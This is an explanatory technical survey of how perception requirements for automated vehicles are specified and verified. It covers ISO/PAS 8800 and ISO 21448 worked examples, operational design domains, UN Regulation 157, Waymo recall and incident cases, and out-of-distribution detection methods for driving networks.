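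Under ISO/PAS 8800, if a component does not fully conform, or meets its requirements for only a limited part of the input space, its developers must identify this and report it to the developers of the "encompassing system", meaning the driving system around it. Suppose a pedestrian detector works in light fog but not in dense fog. Its developers do not have to fix this before the detector can be used, but they must report it. The vehicle team can then keep the car out of dense fog, add another sensor or ask for different requirements. This resembles the perception contract for lane keeping, but with test results instead of a proof on the perception side.

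The rule works best when engineers can describe where the detector fails. For example, they can measure fog and write down a limit. But a detector may also fail on, say, 4% of test images that have nothing obvious in common. These failures are like the holes in a network's learned region that Hodge and colleagues describe. The developers can then report a failure rate, but they can't give the vehicle team a condition to avoid.

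ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for "a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements", but the requirements in the BSI example are much weaker than a complete specification, which nobody can write. A typical requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames, which does not specify what the detector must output for any particular image.

### From missed stop signs to a test score

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. A car sees each sign in many frames, so it can miss the sign in some of them and still stop. The vehicle team uses that limit, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive requirements for the detector. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

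A further requirement is that where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Presumably this means that at most 1% of such frames may contain a false detection. At 30 frames a second, that would still allow one about every three seconds, so the software that processes the detector's output has to filter them out.

The detector's developers then translate all this into targets they can train for. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across four levels of rain, four levels of fog, four glare settings, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration and three degrees of damage to the sign. The data must represent every viable combination of these features. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 classes of sign, and the data set has about 52,000 images. Some combinations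 may not be viable, but many cases will still have one real image or none. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

The images came from Germany and the car was meant for Britain, so the developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain. They trained many candidate networks and chose one. People who had not worked on development then built a separate test set with difficult combinations, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen network's score stayed above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the requirement covers denser fog than that, the rule on partial fulfilment applies. Hawkins says the system would then likely be allowed to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

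### A robot arm that has to stop for people

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, applied the same lifecycle to person detection. In their example, ceiling cameras in a production hall monitor the area around a robot arm, which must stop when a worker comes near but may keep moving when an automated cart does. A hall is much easier to describe than a street, since only trained workers enter it and the operator controls the lighting.

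They accept that an exact formal specification of a person is impossible, so they treat the training data as the specification and use the operational design domain (ODD) to give it structure. The ODD includes, for example, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, taken from industrial standards.

The arm must be unlikely to collide forcefully with a person. For the detector, this requirement became a sufficiently low rate of missed people, tied to a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people and included many hard cases. The detector missed 1,897 of the labelled people, about 25%.

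They then calculated that the system would have to combine nine consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 0.000004, which is below 10⁻⁵. But this compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At 30 frames a second, an hour has 12,000 such groups. If someone stood near the arm all the time and every nine-frame miss were dangerous, there would be about 0.05 dangerous misses an hour, roughly 5,000 times the limit. Groups of 15 frames would meet the limit under the same assumptions.

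The independence assumption is a bigger problem, and Kurzidem and colleagues point it out themselves. They found that the detector struggled with people bending down to tie a shoe, people hidden behind a box they were carrying, and people in unusual clothing such as fire protection suits. Someone who takes three seconds to tie a shoe appears in 90 frames in nearly the same pose, and a detector that misses them in the first frame will probably miss them in most of the others.

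For the next iteration, they chose several cameras to handle hidden body parts and a conventional motion detector to handle unusual poses. They suggest more varied training data for unusual clothing. The motion detector is a sensible addition because it fails for different reasons than the network. But it would not detect a worker lying motionless on the floor, which is also an unusual pose.

The two examples also measure safety differently. Hawkins combines all the detector's requirements into a single mean average precision score. Kurzidem and colleagues count misses instead, because they consider that score unsuitable: it can hide systematic errors. For pedestrians, counting misses seems better, since placing many boxes accurately should not make up for missing a person.

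### One pedestrian requirement, two turns

Hawkins describes a single iteration, and Kurzidem and colleagues report results for one. The example below follows a requirement on a car's pedestrian detector through two iterations, using invented numbers.

At 50 km/h, a person must be in the object list by the time they are 20 metres away for the emergency brake discussed earlier to work. The ODD is city streets by day and night. The engineers' first draft of the requirement reads: "When a pedestrian in the car's path is 20 to 30 metres away, the detector reports them in at least 95% of frames." At 30 frames a second, the car covers those ten metres in about 21 frames, so a few scattered misses do no harm. The engineers record ordinary city driving, have people label it, train the detector and test it on 20,000 other frames. It finds the pedestrian in 96% of them and passes.

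They then sort the results by lighting, which gives the "first turn" column:

| Lighting | Test frames | Found, first turn | Found, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 16,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Night, under a street lamp | 3,000 | 95% | 97% |
| Night, between street lamps | 1,000 | 60% | 88% |
| All | 20,000 | 96% | 98% |

The detector misses people in 40% of frames between lamps, and it fails to detect a person in dark clothes for long runs of frames. The draft requirement was also flawed, because it let good results by day compensate for bad ones at night. The engineers now require 95% in each lighting condition. They also report to the vehicle team that the detector meets the new requirement for only part of the input space.

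In the second iteration, the engineers add a data requirement for people in dark clothes between lamps, make new recordings and retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's weights, and Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that such a change makes earlier proofs and validation results obsolete. The engineers must therefore repeat every test, including those by daylight. They also need new test recordings, because they have studied the failures in the old ones. The result between lamps rises to 88%, which is still too low.

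More data might eventually be enough, but the vehicle team narrows the domain instead by limiting the car to 30 km/h at night on streets with widely spaced lamps. With the same reaction time and brakes, the car now needs about 9.5 metres to stop one metre short of the person. At that distance, someone 1.7 metres tall is about 180 pixels high in the image, compared with 85 pixels at 20 metres. The detector finds 98% of pedestrians at the shorter range and passes. The team could also have kept the speed and added a thermal camera.

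The engineers notice that several of the people the detector still misses are crouching, which a third iteration would address. The requirement is now longer and more useful, but it still doesn't define a pedestrian. The people who labelled the frames decided what counts as one, and each iteration only adds conditions on where and how often the detector must agree with them.

### Hazards that nobody has found yet

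After two iterations, the engineers know about the hazards of darkness and crouching, but the procedure gives them no way to predict what later iterations would reveal or to prove that no other hazards remain.

ISO 21448 has engineers estimate the residual risk from unknown scenarios instead of requiring such a proof. They can do this, for instance, through long drives on public roads that are not planned around known problems. If they found no new kind of failure in the last 100,000 kilometres, any remaining kinds are probably rare on similar roads. This reasoning works for hazards that exist when the test begins and stay the same. But traffic changes, as it did when electric scooters arrived, and a software update can introduce a hazard that the earlier drives could not have revealed.

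Ullrich and colleagues doubt that a general formal solution is a sensible goal for systems built to capture relationships too complex to write down. They propose basing the safety argument on data instead, and checking the assumptions behind the data throughout the system's life. When an assumption fails, developers either narrow the system's scope or change the method. They also concede that current methods cannot meet the challenges AI systems pose.

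### Where the component's targets come from

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. They write that this "is not given for L3 systems". ISO 21448 calls for such a translation but, in their view, is vague about how to do it.

The worked examples support the standards' iterative approach. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and arrives at a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames, but gives neither the number nor the calculation. Kurzidem and colleagues think definite requirements on the network's performance cannot be derived at the start, and recommend approaching them step by step.

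Werling and colleagues offer a method for deriving such targets. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. The researchers estimate from these results that the combined system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. A team can therefore set a modest target for each sensor and calculate the resulting miss rate for the combined system.

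The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. A person who steps out from behind a van may be hidden from the camera and the lidar at once, which would make the true figure worse. BMW also applied its framework to slow motorway traffic, where pedestrians are rare, and city streets at night would be a harder test.

### Deciding when to stop

Kurzidem and colleagues repeat the steps until there is "enough evidence" for a safety argument. How much is enough depends on the acceptance criterion, which depends on what counts as unreasonable risk. ISO defines this as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". No measurement can settle whether a risk is acceptable in this sense, and the company that decides has a financial interest in selling the car.

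Engineers also exercise this kind of judgement outside machine learning, for example when they rate the severity of an airbag failure. The standards limit it by having the manufacturer state its acceptance criterion in terms of harm, independently of the detector's scores. ISO/PAS 8800 adds that developers must justify why a refined requirement still achieves the safety requirement above it. In the pedestrian example, developers can justify lowering the speed at night by the braking distance. If they lowered the threshold from 95% to 85% because the detector scored 88%, they would need to argue that the car still stops in time.

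An outsider can judge such an argument only if the company writes it down. A safety case records it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Hawkins builds part of the safety case at each stage, so that the requirements, the data and the test results each support a specific claim.

### What authorities ask to see

Standards bind manufacturers only where a law or contract refers to them, so regulators' requirements also matter. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to show an approval authority, through documents and an audit, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets a similar requirement for fully automated vehicles and obliges manufacturers to report on safety after approval. Both regulations predate ISO/PAS 8800. According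 to Werling and colleagues, their framework underpinned the regulatory approval of BMW's system.

US federal law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The road safety agency NHTSA acts mainly once the cars are on the road, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. Its files therefore show how iteration works after release.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke this rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus but then set off again too early. The software has features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of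 other road users, so it sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move on.

By this account, the car detected the bus correctly and responded to it, and the errors were in prediction and in choosing between two rules. The software sometimes put the rule against blocking a school bus ahead of the rule to stay stopped for one. Waymo's remedy puts staying stopped first. Engineers could have written this rule, like those Uber added after the Tempe crash, without defining anything in pixels.

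Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, completing the repair eight weeks after that first event. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. Most of those miles provided no evidence about this fault because they were driven before the August release in which it first appeared.

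The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

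Perception may have played a part here, since the car sent a request for a person to decide what its sensors showed. The new rule about staying stopped applies only if the car or a person recognises a school bus with active signals. In Austin, a person made the final decision about this and got it wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined why, so it is unknown how many of them involved perception. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says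 it has received no citations since March.

The fix may well have done what Waymo designed it to do. In ISO 21448's terms, the company removed one functional insufficiency, while others could still produce the same hazardous behaviour. Testing the repaired rule would not have revealed them, but counting the buses that Waymo's vehicles passed after the update did. New problems also keep appearing elsewhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because they had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

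While engineers look for the cause of a fault, a company can also keep its cars out of the situations where it occurs. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA's director of defects investigation, Tanya Topka, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo did restrict its cars after another fault, which could let them drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened the weather limits on where they could operate and updated their maps while it developed a final remedy. According to NHTSA, every affected vehicle had this interim update by 20 April 2026.

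## Restricting where and when the car may drive itself

Engineers can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car may drive itself, without changing the detector or formally defining a pedestrian. For example, if the detector is not good enough for dense fog, they can exclude dense fog from the ODD. How much this helps depends on which conditions the ODD excludes and whether the car can detect that it has left the ODD.

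### How engineers write an ODD

Britain's BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) define terms for describing the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Both sort these conditions into three groups. Scenery covers the road and its surroundings, such as lanes, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, and airborne particles such as fog or smoke. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself, including its speed. For each relevant attribute, engineers state which values the driving function can handle, for example "rain up to 2.5 millimetres an hour".

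Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standards call this an ODD taxonomy, although the attributes describe everything a car could meet and not what one particular car can handle. Shakeri calls the larger set the operational domain (OD). If each attribute *i* has a set of possible values Dᵢ, the operational domain consists of all their combinations:

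OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a list of statements about single attributes, such as "road type = motorway", joined by "and". The ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy it:

ODD = { c ∈ OD : Spec(c) is true }

An operational design domain (ODD) can have a short, precise formal specification, but that specification describes the road and the weather and places no requirement on what the detector outputs in those conditions.

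Engineers also have to decide how to treat attributes that the specification does not mention. Shakeri adopts a permissive reading, under which unmentioned attributes may take any value. An ODD with no clause about smoke then permits driving in smoke, even if no engineer considered it. Under a restrictive reading, the car may drive itself only in conditions that the specification lists. This is safer in principle, but nobody can list every acceptable condition. When the first electric scooters appeared, a car with a restrictive ODD would have had to recognise them as new and stop driving itself near them.

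### A motorway ODD, clause by clause

The following is a short ODD for an invented motorway function, with the effect of each clause on the perception problem:

| Clause | What it removes | What can still turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway with a barrier between the two directions | Junctions, traffic lights, crossings, nearly all oncoming traffic | A driver going the wrong way |
| The law bars pedestrians and cyclists | Nearly everyone on foot, including children at play | A driver standing beside a broken-down car |
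| At most 60 km/h | The need to detect people more than about 27 metres away | Someone who steps out from behind a lorry |
| Daylight | People in the dark between street lamps | Low sun, deep shade under a bridge |
| Light rain at most, visibility of at least 200 metres | Dense fog, heavy rain | Spray from lorries, reflections on a wet road |
| No roadworks | Cones, diversions, most road workers | Roadworks that began an hour ago |

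The 27-metre distance follows from the reaction time, brakes and one-metre margin assumed earlier for emergency braking. Together the clauses remove most of what makes city streets difficult, but they also restrict the function to slow traffic on dry or slightly wet days.

The second clause needs careful wording. Shakeri's own example also combines a motorway, a ban on pedestrians and a limit of 60 km/h. Its description covers roads "where pedestrians are prohibited", but its formula requires that no pedestrian be present. The two versions differ when someone climbs out of a broken-down car, although the automated car needs a pedestrian detector under both. Under the description, the automated car is still inside its ODD and has to detect a person in a setting that was probably rare in training. The formula puts it outside its ODD, but it can discover this only by detecting the person.

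### What remains inside the boundary

People write an ODD in terms of roads and weather, but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues list this "highly limited specifiability" among their safety concerns. In their example, planning a path through an intersection requires a description of the lanes, signals and road users. For a camera, engineers would also have to describe the lighting and the colour and texture of everything in view, and at the level of pixels the possibilities are practically infinite. They therefore suggest using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and leaving the finer details to chance by recording on real roads in varied conditions. This is sensible, but the recordings are likely to miss rare details.

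Even an ODD described in human terms can contain a very large number of combinations. Suppose it has ten attributes, such as rain, light and traffic density, each with four permitted values. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a hundred labelled frames for each would total about 105 million. Restricting an attribute to one value divides the number of combinations by four, so fixing five of the ten attributes leaves only 1,024. This is a good reason to start with a strict ODD.

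Testers can also choose to cover only every pair of values. Ten attributes form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of values each, or 720 in total. Each scene covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough. But such a test set can leave out a combination of three values, such as dark clothes on a wet road at night. A detector might miss a person in those conditions even if it detects people in dark clothes at night and people on wet roads at night.

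Even a cell with plenty of data can have few examples of rare objects. The cell "motorway, daylight, dry, light traffic" can include a man changing a wheel, a mattress on the road or a loose horse. Abrecht and colleagues note that ordinary training gives every image the same weight, although a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and one said that even images of animals are hard to collect because developers have to search their recordings for the right frames.

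### UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 wrote an ODD of this kind into law. It took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver must take over on request. The first version applied to passenger cars, limited the speed to 60 km/h and did not allow lane changes. It permitted the function only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

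Despite the ban on pedestrians, the first version of the regulation also required the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h in front of the car and in plain view, at any speed the system is allowed to drive.

In November 2021 the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules extended the regulation to lorries, buses and coaches. In June 2022 it raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes, with effect from January 2023.

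The higher speed makes the perception problem much harder. With the same reaction time and brakes, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 27 metres to stop before reaching a person, while one at 130 km/h needs 101 metres. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 metres tall is 64 pixels high at the shorter distance and 17 at the longer. Lane changes also require the car to detect fast vehicles approaching from behind. Manufacturers do not have to use the full speed range, so one with weaker sensors can set a lower maximum.

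### Detecting that the car has left its ODD

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions the car's sensors currently measure satisfy the specification. If they do not, the car prompts the driver to take over or stops safely.

If the car checks only the current conditions, it can alert a driver who is looking away too late. Under Regulation No. 157, the car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself, and it then aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. During the ten seconds and the braking, it travels about 200 metres from 60 km/h, or about 520 metres from 130 km/h. When the system can plan for the end of the area where it may drive, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop beforehand. The car can do this with a map, but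 the map doesn't show fog, and a camera may not detect fog from half a kilometre away.

Monitoring is also partly circular, because engineers restrict the ODD to avoid conditions in which perception is unreliable, yet the car may need perception to recognise those conditions. It can check some clauses without perception. It can measure its speed at the wheels, work out from the clock whether it is day, and find the road type from satellite positioning and a map. Fog is probably easier to detect than a pedestrian in fog, because it affects the whole image and lasts for many frames. Roadworks, floodwater and people on the carriageway are harder to detect, and often the car can do so in time only with its cameras, lidar and radar.

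The practitioners Habibullah and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to detect when an operational design domain (ODD) applies and when it has ended. They have to specify what the car should detect, how, and how accurately, so they again face the problem of writing requirements for perception.

Even a check of the road type can fail. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical driver assistance function that steers on motorways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, though they remain responsible. The car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, which the driver accepts. The function then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or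 an object.

Under ISO 26262, their analysis assigns this hazard no integrity level, partly because the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is suitable. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard requires further assessment because the injuries could be severe and the driver might not prevent the crash. The second approach seems more realistic, since a driver who is offered hands-off driving has reason to believe the road is suitable.

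Abbaspour and colleagues derive example requirements for the software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. The software must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. An error rate of 1% would then allow 1,800 wrong results, while the other limit allows only one. If "one false classification" means one unbroken period of error, that period could last six minutes, in which a car at 100 km/h covers ten kilometres. A usable requirement would also limit how long an error may last.

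### One limit for every manoeuvre

An ODD usually sets one limit for each condition, whatever the car is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) test whether this is enough for Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model with 10 billion parameters that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, darkening and brightening. They defined the safe noise limit as the highest tested level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. Across all clips, the limit was a noise standard deviation of 50.

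| Situation | Clips | Safe noise limit | Share of severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |

The last column covers only the runs in which an alteration changed the model's explanation. The study did not simulate collisions, so "severe" refers to the largest changes in the planned path.

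The evidence that the noise limit differs between situations is weak. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested no level between 50 and 70, and the uncertainty ranges for all six situations include both levels. For the clips with a classified situation, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the permitted 2.209 metres, so the overall limit was 50 instead of 70.

Traffic lights have high contrast and stay visible in heavy noise, but a model that misreads one may drive on when it should stop. In lane keeping, errors begin at lower noise levels but usually stay small. If engineers set limits only by when performance starts to decline, they could set the loosest limits where mistakes are most serious. The study covers one model and one data set, so other models may behave differently.

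### Waymo's floods and freeways

Part of a robotaxi's ODD is a boundary on a map. A Waymo filing in California shows the company's approved area in the north of the state, including an extension the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. A car can check this boundary from its position, without recognising anything in an image.

Floods are harder to handle. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that the car had detected the flooded road but continued at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same fault, in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. Detecting the water was therefore not enough to keep the car out of it. Waymo's interim weather limits and map changes were a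 way to keep cars away from such places, so that less depended on how they reacted to water.

Flooding disrupted the service again in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo made the next pause in advance, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety warnings (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A forecast does not depend on the cars' sensors, but it covers a whole region, so Waymo presumably also gave up rides on many streets that were safe.

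Public authorities can also impose temporary boundaries. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that automated vehicles may not enter and must leave if already inside.

Waymo also had to withdraw from freeways. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into sections closed for construction. It resumed them in Phoenix in July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California. Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway driving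 in its other markets but continued service on California's ordinary streets.

A ban only on entering closed construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognise the closures and respond correctly, and their ability to do so was in doubt. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce because freeways are on the map, but it also covers long stretches with no roadworks. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

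## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

A car that stays on permitted roads in permitted weather can still meet an input unlike its training data, such as a person in dark clothes between two street lamps. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that a moving car has no ground truth to compare its object list with, so software can only look for indirect signs of an error. It can compare sensors, check the output against physics or earlier frames, or examine the numbers inside the network. Most OOD detectors use the last method.

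Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, connect such detectors to the specification problem. They expect that pedestrian detection will never have a complete formal description. Developers should therefore make the perception function as good as they can and add safety measures that reduce the risk from its errors.

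### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the raw scores z₁ to z_K into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The simplest OOD detector takes the largest of these numbers, the softmax confidence, and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold such as 0.8. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, car and cyclist, and an image gets the raw scores (4, 1, 1). The confidence in "pedestrian" is 54.6 / 60.0 = 0.91, so the detector raises no alarm. A second image with the scores (10, 7, 7) also gets 0.91, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. But the first image scored much lower for every class, which may mean it resembles none of them.

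The energy score keeps this information. It is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, usually with a minus sign. Without the minus sign, it is about 4.09 for (4, 1, 1) and 10.09 for (10, 7, 7). Familiar images tend to produce high values, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would raise an alarm only for (4, 1, 1). The energy score fails when an unfamiliar object shares enough features with a known class to get high raw scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a deer, which a network trained only on road users may classify as a car with high confidence.

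Such overconfidence is common. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothes. The networks classified about 4,000 of these as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax partly remedies this. At a temperature of 3, the scores (10, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1) give confidences of 0.91 and 0.58 instead of 0.9998 and 0.91, which leaves more room for a threshold between them. In the digit experiment, a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out a large share of the clothing pictures. But (10, 7, 7) still gets the same confidence as (4, 1, 1). A well-known method called ODIN combines temperature with a tiny change to the image that raises the top score, on the theory that the change raises it more for familiar images.

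### Distance from the training data

A detector can also use the features, the numbers from which the last layer computes its raw scores. Developers run the training images through the network and record the average features of each class, μ, and how the features vary together, Σ. For a new input with features *x*, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

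The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the training data's spread. For example, two features might each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.03, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47, although each feature is only one standard deviation from its average in both cases. With a threshold of 3, only (1, −1) raises an alarm.

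Distance helps only if the network has learned features that differ between familiar and unfamiliar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated them barely better than chance. A network trained only to tell pedestrians from vehicles may likewise lack the features that separate a pedestrian from a statue.

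Nitsch and colleagues built an early detector for cars that identifies unfamiliar objects by their distance from known classes. During training, a second network generated artificial images near the boundaries between classes, and the classifier learned to give every class equal confidence on these images. They then computed the average raw scores for each class. For a new object, their best detector measures the angle between the object's raw scores and the average for its most likely class. This check adds almost no computing time, and developers don't have to collect unfamiliar images.

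The familiar objects were road users cut out of KITTI images, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve for recognising familiar objects, where 100 is perfect. The angle scored 89.9, and the same network's softmax confidence scored 79.0. With nuScenes as the familiar data, the scores were 91.5 and 75.0. The detector also flagged a Viennese horse-drawn carriage that softmax had classified as a car with high confidence. The test was fairly easy, though, because ImageNet photographs differ from street scenes in much more than their subject. Some of the photographs probably also showed cars, which the test counted as unfamiliar.

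### Rebuilt images and recorded activations

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. The emergency-braking prototype SMIRK uses a detector of this type. Such a detector can fail because an autoencoder that has learned edges and surfaces in general may also rebuild an unfamiliar object well.

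In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross added a part to a perception network that rebuilds the input image, and trained it on 2,392 synthetic street images at dawn. They tested it on other dawn images and on images in other weather, light and seasons. They measured the quality of the rebuilt images in decibels, where 20 means a typical error of 10% of the brightness range and 13 means 22%. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 and most others between 13 and 20, so no threshold could sort single frames reliably. Averages over 50 frames separated the groups completely. At the data's five frames a second, 50 frames take ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres, so the method is fast enough to detect nightfall but much too slow to detect a person stepping off the kerb.

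Activation monitors compare each neuron's value with those recorded in training. The monitor for the Audi network, described earlier, raises an alarm when a value leaves its recorded range. Suppose 100,000 training images set the ranges for 1,000 neurons. A new image from the same source falls outside any one neuron's range with a probability of at most 2 in 100,001, so up to 2% of familiar images would raise an alarm unless developers widen the ranges. Range monitors also miss unusual combinations of individually ordinary values, such as the point (1, −1) from the distance example.

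Another kind of activation monitor records only whether each neuron is on or off. An image might produce the pattern 1011 in four neurons, and the monitor raises an alarm if no training image produced that pattern. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so many familiar images will produce new ones. Developers can make the monitor accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons, but it will then also accept more unfamiliar images.

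### Disagreement, and comparison with words

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, and its score is how much their outputs disagree. If three networks give a shape a probability of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 of being a pedestrian, the average is 0.57 and the disagreement is large enough to raise an alarm. If all three give 0.57, the average is the same and the shape is ambiguous, but there is no disagreement and therefore no alarm. Running several networks takes a lot of computing power. A less demanding substitute runs one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, but it needed 100 passes per object in the tests by Nitsch and colleagues. Ensembles also fail when their members share a gap in the training data and all classify a deer as a car.

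Recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures to represent images and phrases as comparable lists of numbers. The detector compares an image, or one object cut out of it, with the names of the familiar classes, and the score is its similarity to the best-matching name. An ordinary car might score 0.31 against "car" and a horse-drawn carriage only 0.21, so a threshold of 0.25 would flag the carriage. Developers can also list names of unfamiliar things, such as "horse" or "sofa", and flag any input that matches one of these better than it matches the familiar names.

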